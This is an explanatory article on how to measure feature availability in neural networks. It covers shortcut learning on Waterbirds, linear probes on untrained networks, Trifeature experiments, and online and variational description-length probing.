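# How to measure the availability of a feature to a neural network: decodability, description length, complexity and signal strength

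## What is feature availability, and what must a measure of it do?

Feature availability is how easily a neural network can extract a piece of evidence from its input and use it. Researchers distinguish it from the quality of the evidence, because networks often rely on evidence that is easy to extract when the same data contains better evidence. For example, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on an object's texture, whereas people rely on its shape. The classifiers can therefore mislabel a hairless cat because its skin is wrinkled like an elephant's. This example comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced availability as a counterpart to predictive value. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) still calls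 it "much harder to uniquely define mathematically".

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and chooses between two labels by checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. A hidden layer computes a set of such weighted sums between the input and the output. Each sum then passes through a fixed nonlinear function called an activation, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Gradient training finds the weights by repeatedly changing them all a little in the direction that most reduces the error on labelled examples. This procedure does not specify which property of the input the network must use to reduce the error.

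### A bird and its background

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of one photograph collection and pasted onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a version in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set stand in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. In the test set, the background matches the bird only half the time.

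A network could label these images by the bird or by the landscape behind it. Each is a feature, meaning a function of the input that could serve as evidence for the label. Paren defines a feature more precisely as any function that turns an input into a single number, whose sign gives a label. A photograph has countless features under this definition. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say the field often uses semi-synthetic images because it lacks a general and rigorous definition. In those images, the experimenter inserted the features and knows what they are.

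The predictivity of a feature is the share of training examples on which the feature alone gives the correct label. For labels y of +1 or −1 and a feature f, it is the probability that y = sign f(x) for an example x from the training set. The background in Lim and colleagues' training set has a predictivity of 0.95, and the bird, read without error, has a predictivity of 1. (Their own score, "predictability", averages the product of label and feature. It equals twice the predictivity minus one, or 0.90 for the background.)

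Here the bird is the core feature, which is more predictive but less available, and the background is the shortcut feature, which is less predictive but more available. Other authors define shortcuts differently. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three uses of the term in the literature: a feature that fails once the data change, one with no causal link to the label, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can destroy. They observe that all three share the assumption that a shortcut is easy to learn.

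### Testing reliance where the features disagree

Reliance is how far a trained network's decisions follow a feature. Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor measure of it, since bird and background indicate the same label in 95% of the training set. Images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are more informative because the two features indicate different labels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 1,200 Waterbirds images in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and varied the predictivity of the background. They then tested it on congruent images, where both features indicate the same label, and on incongruent ones, where they don't. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the congruent images and fell steeply on the incongruent ones.

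A cruder test scrambles one or more features across the test inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that could use one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive. Scrambling the 249 complex features left the network's score for separating the classes at a perfect 1.0, while scrambling the simple one lowered it to 0.5, which is chance.

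Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified, however. When reeds half hide a bird in front of a clearly visible lake, the lake may be better evidence of that image's class, even if birds are better evidence on average. To measure how much reliance is justified, Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data in which each feature is a number drawn from a bell curve, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ makes the feature more predictive. For such data, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method, gives the best possible classifier.

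For example, a core feature could have predictivity 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and a shortcut 0.85 (μ = 1.04), with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. These values all come from Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The optimal weight on the shortcut is then proportional to 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28, or 0.27, and the weight on the core feature to 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04, or 0.66. When the features conflict, the best classifier therefore predicts the class indicated by the shortcut if the shortcut's value is more than about two and a half times the core feature's in magnitude. This happens at roughly one in six of the conflicting points on their evenly spaced test grid, so a network that follows the shortcut at those points is not making a mistake.

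Their score for reliance on the shortcut compares the network's decisions with each feature in turn. For n test inputs, with sᵢ and cᵢ the values of the shortcut and core feature and ŷᵢ the decision on input i:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(cᵢ)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Eight invented Waterbirds decisions illustrate how the scores work. A decision is 1 for waterbird and 0 for landbird. Water backgrounds and waterbirds are coded as +1, and land backgrounds and landbirds as −1.

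| Background | Bird | Network | Optimal classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| water | waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| water, very clear | landbird, half hidden | 1 | 1 |
| water | landbird | 1 | 0 |
| land | waterbird | 0 | 1 |
| land | waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| land | landbird | 0 | 0 |
| land | landbird | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 for five images. Four of them show water and one shows land, so the sum for the background is 4 − 1 = 3. Three show a waterbird and two show a landbird, so the sum for the bird is 3 − 2 = 1. The network's reliance on the background is therefore (2/8) × (3 − 1) = 0.5. For the optimal classifier, the sum is 1 for the background and 3 for the bird, which gives a reliance of −0.5. The network's shortcut bias is the difference between the two reliances, 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A network that split the four conflicting images evenly would have a reliance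 of 0, which looks neutral, but its shortcut bias would still be 0.5.

Hermann and colleagues give the range of both reliance and bias as −1 to +1. For reliance, this holds if decisions take the values 1 and 0, as above. If decisions take the values +1 and −1, as the paper's labels do, the factor has to be 1/n. Bias is the difference between two reliance scores, so it could in principle reach 2, if the network always follows the shortcut and the optimal classifier always follows the core feature.

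Li and colleagues measure bias without an optimal classifier. They count how often a network assigns different labels to two images that show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and how often it assigns the same label to two images that show different kinds of bird on the same background. A network that looks only at the background gets every pair wrong and has the maximum bias of 1, while one that looks only at the bird has a bias of 0. The method suits real photographs, for which nobody can compute the optimal classifier. But because errors are defined by the true labels, the bias score also includes cases in which following the background was the best available guess.

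### The circularity problem

Hermann and colleagues introduce the term "availability" for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. If availability meant only this, no result could count against an explanation based on it, because we would say that a network relied on the background because the background was more available, and our only evidence for that would be the network's reliance on it.

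Part of Hermann and colleagues' own work is circular in this way. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird because accuracy fell steeply on incongruent Waterbirds images and predictivity could not account for the fall. Their next experiment avoids this circularity because it tested a prediction that could have been wrong. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour, expecting beforehand that each change would make the background less available, and accuracy on the incongruent images went up.

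*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, an essay on the goals that training might give an AI system, draws a parallel distinction about simplicity. Under what it calls "trivial simplicity", simpler hypotheses are more probable by definition. Occam's razor is a substantive claim only because it starts from an independent notion of simplicity. Availability must likewise be defined independently of the preferences it is supposed to explain.

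Circularity can also return through the choice of features. Lim and colleagues compute their availability score from the network's gradients, without reference to its preferences. But to find a "shortcut label" for each real dataset, they inspected the trained network's test predictions and picked, by hand, a labelling that fitted them. They then showed that this labelling had a higher availability score than the true labels. The result is informative about the score, since a labelling chosen this way need not have scored highly, but it is weaker evidence that the score could have identified the shortcut in advance. Li and colleagues' definition has a related limit, because it identifies a shortcut by the errors of an already trained network. They prove that some shortcut must exist wherever a core feature exists and the network's accuracy is imperfect, but the theorem does not specify which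 feature it will be.

The remedy is to measure availability before the features compete. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) first recorded how well each feature could be decoded from an untrained network, then trained networks on data in which two features predicted the label equally well.

### What a good measure has to do

Besides being fixed in advance, an availability score should be independent of predictivity. If an experimenter resamples the training images so that the background matches the bird 80% of the time instead of 95%, the background becomes worse evidence but no harder to see, so its availability should not change. Lim and colleagues' score fails this test, because the availability of a shortcut label rose as they strengthened its correlation with the true label. Hermann and colleagues object for the same reason to an earlier notion of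 feature "strength", which in their view conflates predictivity and availability. A score with this fault may predict quite well how much a network relies on a feature, but it cannot show how much of that reliance is due to ease of extraction.

A measure of availability should also put different features on one scale. Hermann and colleagues control availability by amplification, the factor by which they scale or repeat a feature's signal in the input, and by nesting, the number of random nonlinear layers they pass the feature through before it enters the input. They vary one while holding the other equal for both features, so their results can't be used to compare a signal that is ten times weaker with one that is two layers deeper. Paren's experiments use k-parities, features that are 1 when an odd number of k chosen input bits are 1, and he grades them by the length of the bit string. This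 grading ranks parities but can't be used to decide whether a colour is more available than a shape.

The measure must also be computable on real data. Experimenters know a feature's amplification when they build the input themselves, but not when the feature is a lake in a photograph. Similarly, Paren considers it hard to count the straight pieces in the decision boundary that a feature requires when the dataset is not a toy one.

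Finally, the measure must predict how much a network relies on a feature, relative to an optimal classifier, on inputs where the features disagree. Lim and colleagues report a case where their own score failed to do this. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Waterbirds images with the birds made 40% smaller. Labelling by background alone had lower availability than the true labels throughout training, yet the network's test predictions were closer to the background labels. They attribute the misranking to another shortcut. Most training images show landbirds, and the network began by labelling every image a landbird.

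### The families of measure and a four-point example

Existing measures of availability quantify different things. Hermann and Lampinen use decodability, the accuracy that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations) reaches for a feature. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has those activations, and the related V-information is the information about the feature that a restricted class of predictors can use. Complexity measures assess the feature itself, by the length of the shortest program that computes it or by the layers and training steps that a network needs to learn it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, weigh a feature's complexity against its predictive power. They predict that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex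 feature once there is enough training data for the complex feature's better predictions to outweigh its longer description. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares complexity with importance inside a network during training, and finds no preference for simple features after the first pass through the data but a clear one by the end. Signal strength covers amplification and, in images, pixel footprint, the area that carries the feature. Lim and colleagues' score measures alignment with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between inputs that is derived from the network's gradients and governs which functions the network learns fastest.

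Paren suspects that the choice among notions of simplicity matters little in practice. They all reflect the information needed to describe a function, he argues, and are therefore likely to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. He gives no measurements in support, and signal strength is missing from his list. A small constructed case is enough to separate strength from complexity. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the input be the pair (2a, b). There are four possible inputs and three features of interest:

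| Input | a | b | ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (2, −1) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear classifier can read a from the first coordinate and b from the second. The two are equally simple, but the signal for a is twice as strong. No linear classifier can compute the product ab, known as XOR. Its weighted sum would have to be above the threshold at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and below it at (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Both pairs have the origin as their midpoint, so the sum there would have to be both above and below the threshold, which is impossible. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute ab, since ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 at all four points.

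Any two of these features can be compared when they are equally predictive. To compare a with b, an experimenter trains a network on (2, 1) and (−2, −1), where both features give the correct label, and tests it on the other two inputs, where they disagree. To compare b with ab, the experimenter trains it on (2, 1) and (2, −1) instead. Both features have a predictivity of 1 in each case, so the training data give an optimal classifier no reason to favour either. The result for b and ab is harder to predict, because b has the weaker signal of the two linear features, ab needs a hidden layer, and the definition of availability does not determine which disadvantage is greater.

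## Can a linear probe on an untrained network predict which feature will be learned?

Hermann and Lampinen proposed using decodability from an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features a network might use. Because the score is measured before training, it avoids the circularity problem.

### How the measurement works

1. Build the network and give its weights random starting values, with no training.
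2. Pass a set of images through it and record the activations h at one layer. The weights stay frozen throughout.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature's value from h alone. For a feature with K possible values, such as seven colours, this is a multinomial logistic regression. It has a weight vector wₖ and an offset cₖ for each value, and it gives value k the probability exp(wₖ·h + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + cⱼ).
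4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images left out of its training, and compare it with chance, which is 1/K when the values are equally common.
5. Repeat for every feature and every layer of interest.

Random weights can be informative because the output layer of a classifier is itself a linear classifier on the activations below it. If training changed only that layer, it would do the same job as a probe on the same activations. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a related limiting case, the "lazy" regime, in which a network behaves like a fixed kernel throughout training and the accuracy of a final-layer probe matches the network's own. In the "rich" regime, where the hidden layers learn new features, the two accuracies differ. For networks in that regime, only experiments can show whether the initial activations predict what the network will learn.

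### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature, a dataset of images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They rendered every combination 100 times, for 100,000 images in all, placing the object at random and rotating it by up to 45 degrees. In each experiment, they trained on seven values of each feature and held out the other three, so chance accuracy was one in seven, or 14.3%. They used two networks, AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, and the more modern ResNet-50. They probed three upper layers of AlexNet (the last convolutional layer and two fully connected ones) and the last convolutional output of ResNet-50, both before and after the network averages it over the image.

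Before training, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. This order held in ResNet-50 and at all three AlexNet layers probed. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on 4,900 images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. In one version every shape had its own colour, and in the other every shape had its own texture. Afterwards they probed the networks with images in which the features varied independently. Colour was always substantially more decodable than shape, and shape was always substantially more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label. In AlexNet this happened to shape when it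 was paired with colour, and to texture when it was paired with shape.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the outcome in these image experiments was decodability after training, which is a poor substitute for reliance. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that intermediate layers may still encode shape when shape does not determine the output. Hermann and Lampinen did not test the redundantly trained networks on images where the two features disagreed. Second, there were only two pairs of features, so a score unrelated to the outcome would have predicted both winners one time in four. The second architecture adds less evidence than a fresh test would, because it ranked the same features in the same images.

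When one feature was the label and another matched it in only some images, training always made the label feature more decodable. The correlated feature's decodability stayed at its initial level or fell, by roughly the same amount whether the correlation was weak or fairly strong. It rose slightly only when the two features matched in 90% of images.

### An easy feature against a better one

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network can rely more on an easily extracted feature than on a more predictive one. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried a linear feature, which a single layer of weights can extract, and the other 16 carried an XOR feature, the parity of two bits. The XOR feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the linear feature's predictivity ranged from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. They trained a five-layer network on 256 strings, five times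 for each setting. They measured its reliance on each feature using test strings in which the other feature carried no information about the label.

When the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the XOR feature 0.9, the network relied more on the linear feature. This preference has no statistical justification. Each feature disagreed with the label independently of the other, so the two conflict on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of strings, and the XOR feature is right on 0.18/0.26 = 69% of those. A classifier that could compute both features would therefore be most accurate if it always followed the XOR feature when they conflict.

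*Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"* reports that, before training on this task, a probe decoded the linear feature with about 75% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, and could not decode the XOR feature above chance. In the same supplement, a network trained with the linear feature at a predictivity of only 0.65 learned that feature first, then used it less as it learned the XOR feature, but its use of the XOR feature stayed below 80%.

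The initial probe therefore predicted which feature the network would learn first, but it could not have predicted which one the network would end up relying on. The values of the features don't depend on their predictivity, so a probe on the untrained network gives the same scores at a predictivity of 0.65 as at 0.8. Yet the network relied mainly on the XOR feature when the linear one was a poor predictor, and mainly on the linear feature at 0.8. Predicting reliance therefore also requires an estimate of how much predictivity it takes to offset a difference in availability, and one pair of features with one crossing point is far too little data for that.

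Theory supports the advantage of the linear feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random samples of the data. The true rule is XOR, but the data also contain a linear feature correlated with the label. The linear feature eventually suppresses the XOR signal, and the paper proves that the linear feature always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

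### Width and the ceiling on accuracy

A linear probe on a wide random network can reach the maximum accuracy of 100% for almost any feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) encodes pairs of numbers with 256 random cosine functions, passes the result through an untrained two-layer network, and fits a linear readout to recover the original pair. The readout recovers more of the variance as the network gets wider, and nearly all of it at about 100 units, which is as much as it recovers from a trained network of that width. This agrees with a classical result that a linear readout of enough random features can approximate any function in a very broad class.

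In the four-point example with inputs (2a, b), a linear probe on the raw input gets both a and b right at all four points, so its accuracy does not rank them. For the product ab, the best linear rule gets three points right, for instance by predicting +1 only at (2, 1), which is wrong at (−2, −1). A fitted logistic probe does worse, because the gradients from the four points cancel when every weight is zero. The best fit therefore has zero weights and gives both labels a probability of one half.

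Now suppose the probe reads an untrained hidden layer instead. Each unit computes ReLU(w₁·2a + w₂·b), with both weights drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Because the inputs come in opposite pairs, every unit is active at exactly two of the four points. These two points have the same value of a in 70% of draws and the same value of b in the other 30%. Sharing a is more common because the signal for a is twice as strong.

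With three or more units, a probe can decode any labelling of the four points unless all the units are active at the same two points. Every unit then outputs zero at the other two, so no probe can tell them apart. Of a, b and ab, the probe can then decode only a if those other two points share a value of a, and only b if they share a value of b.

| What the probe reads | a | b | ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
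| Raw input, best linear rule | 4 of 4 points | 4 of 4 points | 3 of 4 points |
| Raw input, fitted logistic probe | 4 of 4 points | 4 of 4 points | chance |
| Three random units, probability that a linear rule gets all four points right | 99.4% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Ten random units, same probability | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

On the raw input, the probe distinguishes ab from a and b but does not show that a is stronger than b. With three random units, a is slightly more decodable than the other two, which are nearly tied. With ten, the probe does not distinguish the three features. The features are the same in every row, so a feature's decodability means little until the experimenter has fixed a width.

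Probes on large untrained networks don't always reach near-perfect accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 concepts in a 24-layer model. Before training, the median accuracy was 0.653 and no concept reached 0.99. At the first trained checkpoint the median was 0.998, and at every trained checkpoint at least 145 concepts reached 0.99. Ranking features by probe accuracy is therefore more informative before training than after it, at least for features as hard to decode as these.

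### Which layer, and which examples?

Results on Navon, Hermann and Lampinen's second image dataset, show how much probe accuracy depends on layer and architecture. Each image is a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture). The dataset had 3,250 images, and training used 23 letters, so chance was 4.3%. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded both features with more than 60% accuracy. Probes on ResNet-50 reached about 25%, and slightly less after the averaging step. Accuracy also fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, on both Navon and Trifeature. The order of the Trifeature features stayed the same across these layers, but the order might change for features whose scores are closer together.

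One reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper asked for results from all layers, but it is not obvious which layers should count. In trained vision networks, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for a shortcut. Earlier blocks tended to encode the shortcut feature, while later blocks tended to lose the core feature. A probe on only the final hidden layer would miss part of this process.

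The score also depends on the examples used to fit the probe. In the 2020 experiment, a linear feature in a 32-bit input was about 75% decodable from the untrained network. In a later paper from the same group, a linear feature in an input of the same length was at least 98% decodable. The networks and datasets differed, so the gap does not show a difference between the features. If features are correlated in the examples, the probe can also learn a shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the maximum-margin linear classifier has a simplicity bias. Whitening the activations first, which removes their correlations and gives every direction the same variance, reduces that bias. Hermann and Lampinen avoided the problem by fitting their probes to images with uncorrelated features.

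### Is the score about the network or the input?

Another reviewer of the paper thought the visual results were predictable without any network. The reviewer argued that colour can be read from a single pixel, while recognising a shape requires tolerance to shifts and rotations, and recognising a texture requires statistics over many pixels. On this view, a simple pre-deep-learning classifier would put colour, shape and texture in the same order. Another panel member added that colour survives blurring, whereas shape and especially texture depend on finer detail. A third reviewer did not share the main concern, because ease of learning was the subject of the study.

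The objection does not refute the prediction, but if the raw input already gives the right order, the random network is unnecessary. An experiment on molecules suggests that the input and the architecture can account for nearly all of a probe's score. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained graph network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one for every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. A probe on the raw input would therefore be a useful baseline for any claim that untrained activations predict learning.

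*Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the raw input and treats features with disproportionately large weights as suspected shortcuts. This assumes that shortcuts are linearly separable and genuine causes are not, so the method cannot test whether linear decodability identifies shortcuts. It would also flag a core feature that is linear.

### What changes after training

A probe on a trained network measures the effects of training as well as how accessible the feature was before training. Those effects are large even when the features do not compete. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two features of a 32-bit input through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits.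 The two were statistically independent and equally important to the task, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the network represented each feature by reversing the probe: they predicted the activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of the total variance explained. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the figures in a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary probe would miss this difference, since the network's output layer is linear and gets both features right.

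Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a network can build a parity from several different sets of intermediate functions, and its activations may match those functions more closely than the parity itself. The gap disappeared when the team both counted every pattern of the four relevant bits and trained the hard feature first. Frequency also mattered, as a feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less of the variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

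These shares affect which features later classifiers rely on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of such networks, with labels that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when the features were weak predictors, but relied more on the easy feature as predictivity rose. So among features that a network has already learned, variance can reveal a preference that isn't visible in accuracy.

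However, the variance a feature explains after training is no more reliable as a guide to what was available at the start. In images of single objects, shape explained the largest share of the variance in ResNets' activations, although colour was the easiest feature to learn and shape the slowest. Training settings also change the shares. Kutluozen and colleagues compared networks of 1,024 units trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The linear readout recovered the original numbers perfectly in both, but those numbers explained 99% of the variance in the activations with the penalty and 78% without it.

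### Later tests of the prediction

The closest recent test uses frozen networks, some of them untrained. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each class of handwritten digit its own texture. They then trained logistic probes to classify the digit from ten kinds of representation, including raw pixels and the features of a randomly initialized ResNet-50 and vision transformer. The share of training images in which the texture matched the digit varied from 10% to 100%. In the test images, every digit had the wrong texture.

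With a 10% match, average accuracy on the conflicting images was 0.589, and the representations from which shape was more decodable did much better than the others. But with ten classes, a 10% match makes the texture uninformative, so the test comes close to measuring the decodability of shape a second time, which weakens it as a test of prediction. With a 100% match, average accuracy fell to 0.005, so none of the ten representations can have scored above 0.05, however decodable the shape was. Neither condition compares the decodability of the two features and then checks which one the classifier uses. The classifier was also a probe on frozen activations, whereas the original claim concerns networks whose hidden layers learn.

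Park and colleagues trained small networks end to end on photographs with added textures. Networks that first saw textures matching the object 10% of the time correctly classified 30.5% of images in which texture and object conflicted. After one pass through data in which the texture shortcut was common, they got 4.7% right, and after 48 passes they got none right. A probe in the first epochs would therefore have measured a network quite unlike the final one.

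A probe at initialization also can't detect the effect of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer, on images of digits with an added pixel that acts as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD performed better on the digit. When it was bright, Muon did better, because it learned both features together while SGD favoured the dominant pixel. Both optimizers can start from the same random weights, so an initial probe would give identical scores for both.

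A probe can miss information even in the starting weights. A ReLU unit contributes the same amount to the output if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, and a linear probe can compensate for that change by rescaling its own weights. But Wang (2026) proves in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* that rescaling a network's units this way can decide whether they all come to share a learned feature or one unit learns it alone. The networks in the proof end with the same predictions, so the result concerns where a feature is stored more than how far the network relies on it. In experiments with two competing features, the scale also changed how the features were assigned.

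## What does a probe's description length add to its accuracy?

A probe can decode two features equally well even if it needs far more examples, or a far more complex rule, to learn one of them. Accuracy measures only the probe's final performance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed description length, measured in bits, as a score that also reflects how hard the feature is for the probe to learn.

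Voita and Titov compared a probe's accuracy with its description length using a control task designed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The real task is to label each word in an English text with its part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. Voita and Titov probed the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. This layer represents each word without its context. The probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, so judged by accuracy alone, the layer encodes the random tags better. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 kilobits for the real ones.

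Mutual information, the classical measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would not help here because it ignores effort altogether. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, however hard the code is to break. (V-information avoids this by restricting the predictors.)

### The online code

A prediction can serve as a code. If a probe gives the correct value a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that value. This is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 bits at p = 0.97. The total over a dataset is the probe's usual training loss, measured in bits. The receiver also needs the probe, however, and the online code supplies it without transmitting any weights:

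1. The sender and receiver both have the activations x₁ to xₙ. They agree on a probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ values of the feature with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per value if the feature has K possible values.
3. Both train the probe on the values sent so far. They obtain identical probes, because they started from the same weights and used the same data.
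4. The sender encodes the next block of values with that probe's predictions. Both then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no values remain.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and j runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent.

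For example, the table compares an easy binary feature with a hard one, each with 1,000 values split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600.

| Examples | Easy: bits per label | Easy: total | Hard: bits per label | Hard: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.05 | 30 |
| All | | 170 | | 340 |

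Both probes end with a loss of 0.05 bits, so comparing the final probes would show no difference. The description length is still twice as long for the hard feature, because its probe predicted poorly until it had been trained on 400 examples.

The total also splits into the bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe and a remainder. If the final probe for each feature has an average loss of 0.05 bits per label, the first part is 50 bits for 1,000 labels, which leaves 120 bits for the easy feature and 290 for the hard one. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, informally interpreted this remainder as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim. It shows that, on average, the remainder is at least the number of bits needed to specify the trained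 weights, given the inputs and the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. The remainder is therefore, on average, an upper bound on the size of the learned rule.

### The variational code

Voita and Titov's second method transmits the weights explicitly. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights. The sender then fits a distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be precise and wide for weights that hardly matter. The length is

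L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ) ]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to move from α to β, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits to encode. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes unneeded units. On ELMo's middle layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

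The two codes gave similar description lengths in these experiments. On that layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits with the variational code and 96 with the online code, and the random tags took 470 and 515. Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code much worse than the online code on images. Voita and Titov tentatively attribute that result to the particular variational method used. The online code is easier to implement because it only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly.

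Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of ELMo's top two layers by accuracy, but not by description length.

### Extractability in pretrained language models

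Hermann and Lampinen's experiments did not establish how much more predictive a harder feature must be before a network stops relying on the easier one. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) studied this trade-off in language models.

After researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. It did this even though word overlap was misleading in 10% of the training examples that contained it. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the better feature was decodable, but the fine-tuned model did not use it.

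Lovering and colleagues measure a feature's extractability by its online code length, where a shorter code means the feature is easier to extract. Their target and spurious features correspond to the core and shortcut features here. Relative extractability is the shortcut's code length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

Their training sets began with equal numbers of examples with both features (label 1) and with neither (label 0). They then added examples with only the shortcut, also labeled 0, which made up between 0 and 50% of the training set. The core feature always gives the correct label, but the shortcut is wrong on the added examples, so its predictivity is one minus their share of the set.

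In a preliminary experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, its code length (0.29 kilobits) was similar to the shortcut's (0.36 kilobits), and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its code length was 398 kilobits, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

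In the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained models to judge whether sentences generated from templates were grammatical. They used 20 pairs of features, each combining a core feature, which was a grammatical rule such as agreement between subject and verb, with a shortcut such as the sentence's length, its tense or the presence of particular words. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network that used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences.

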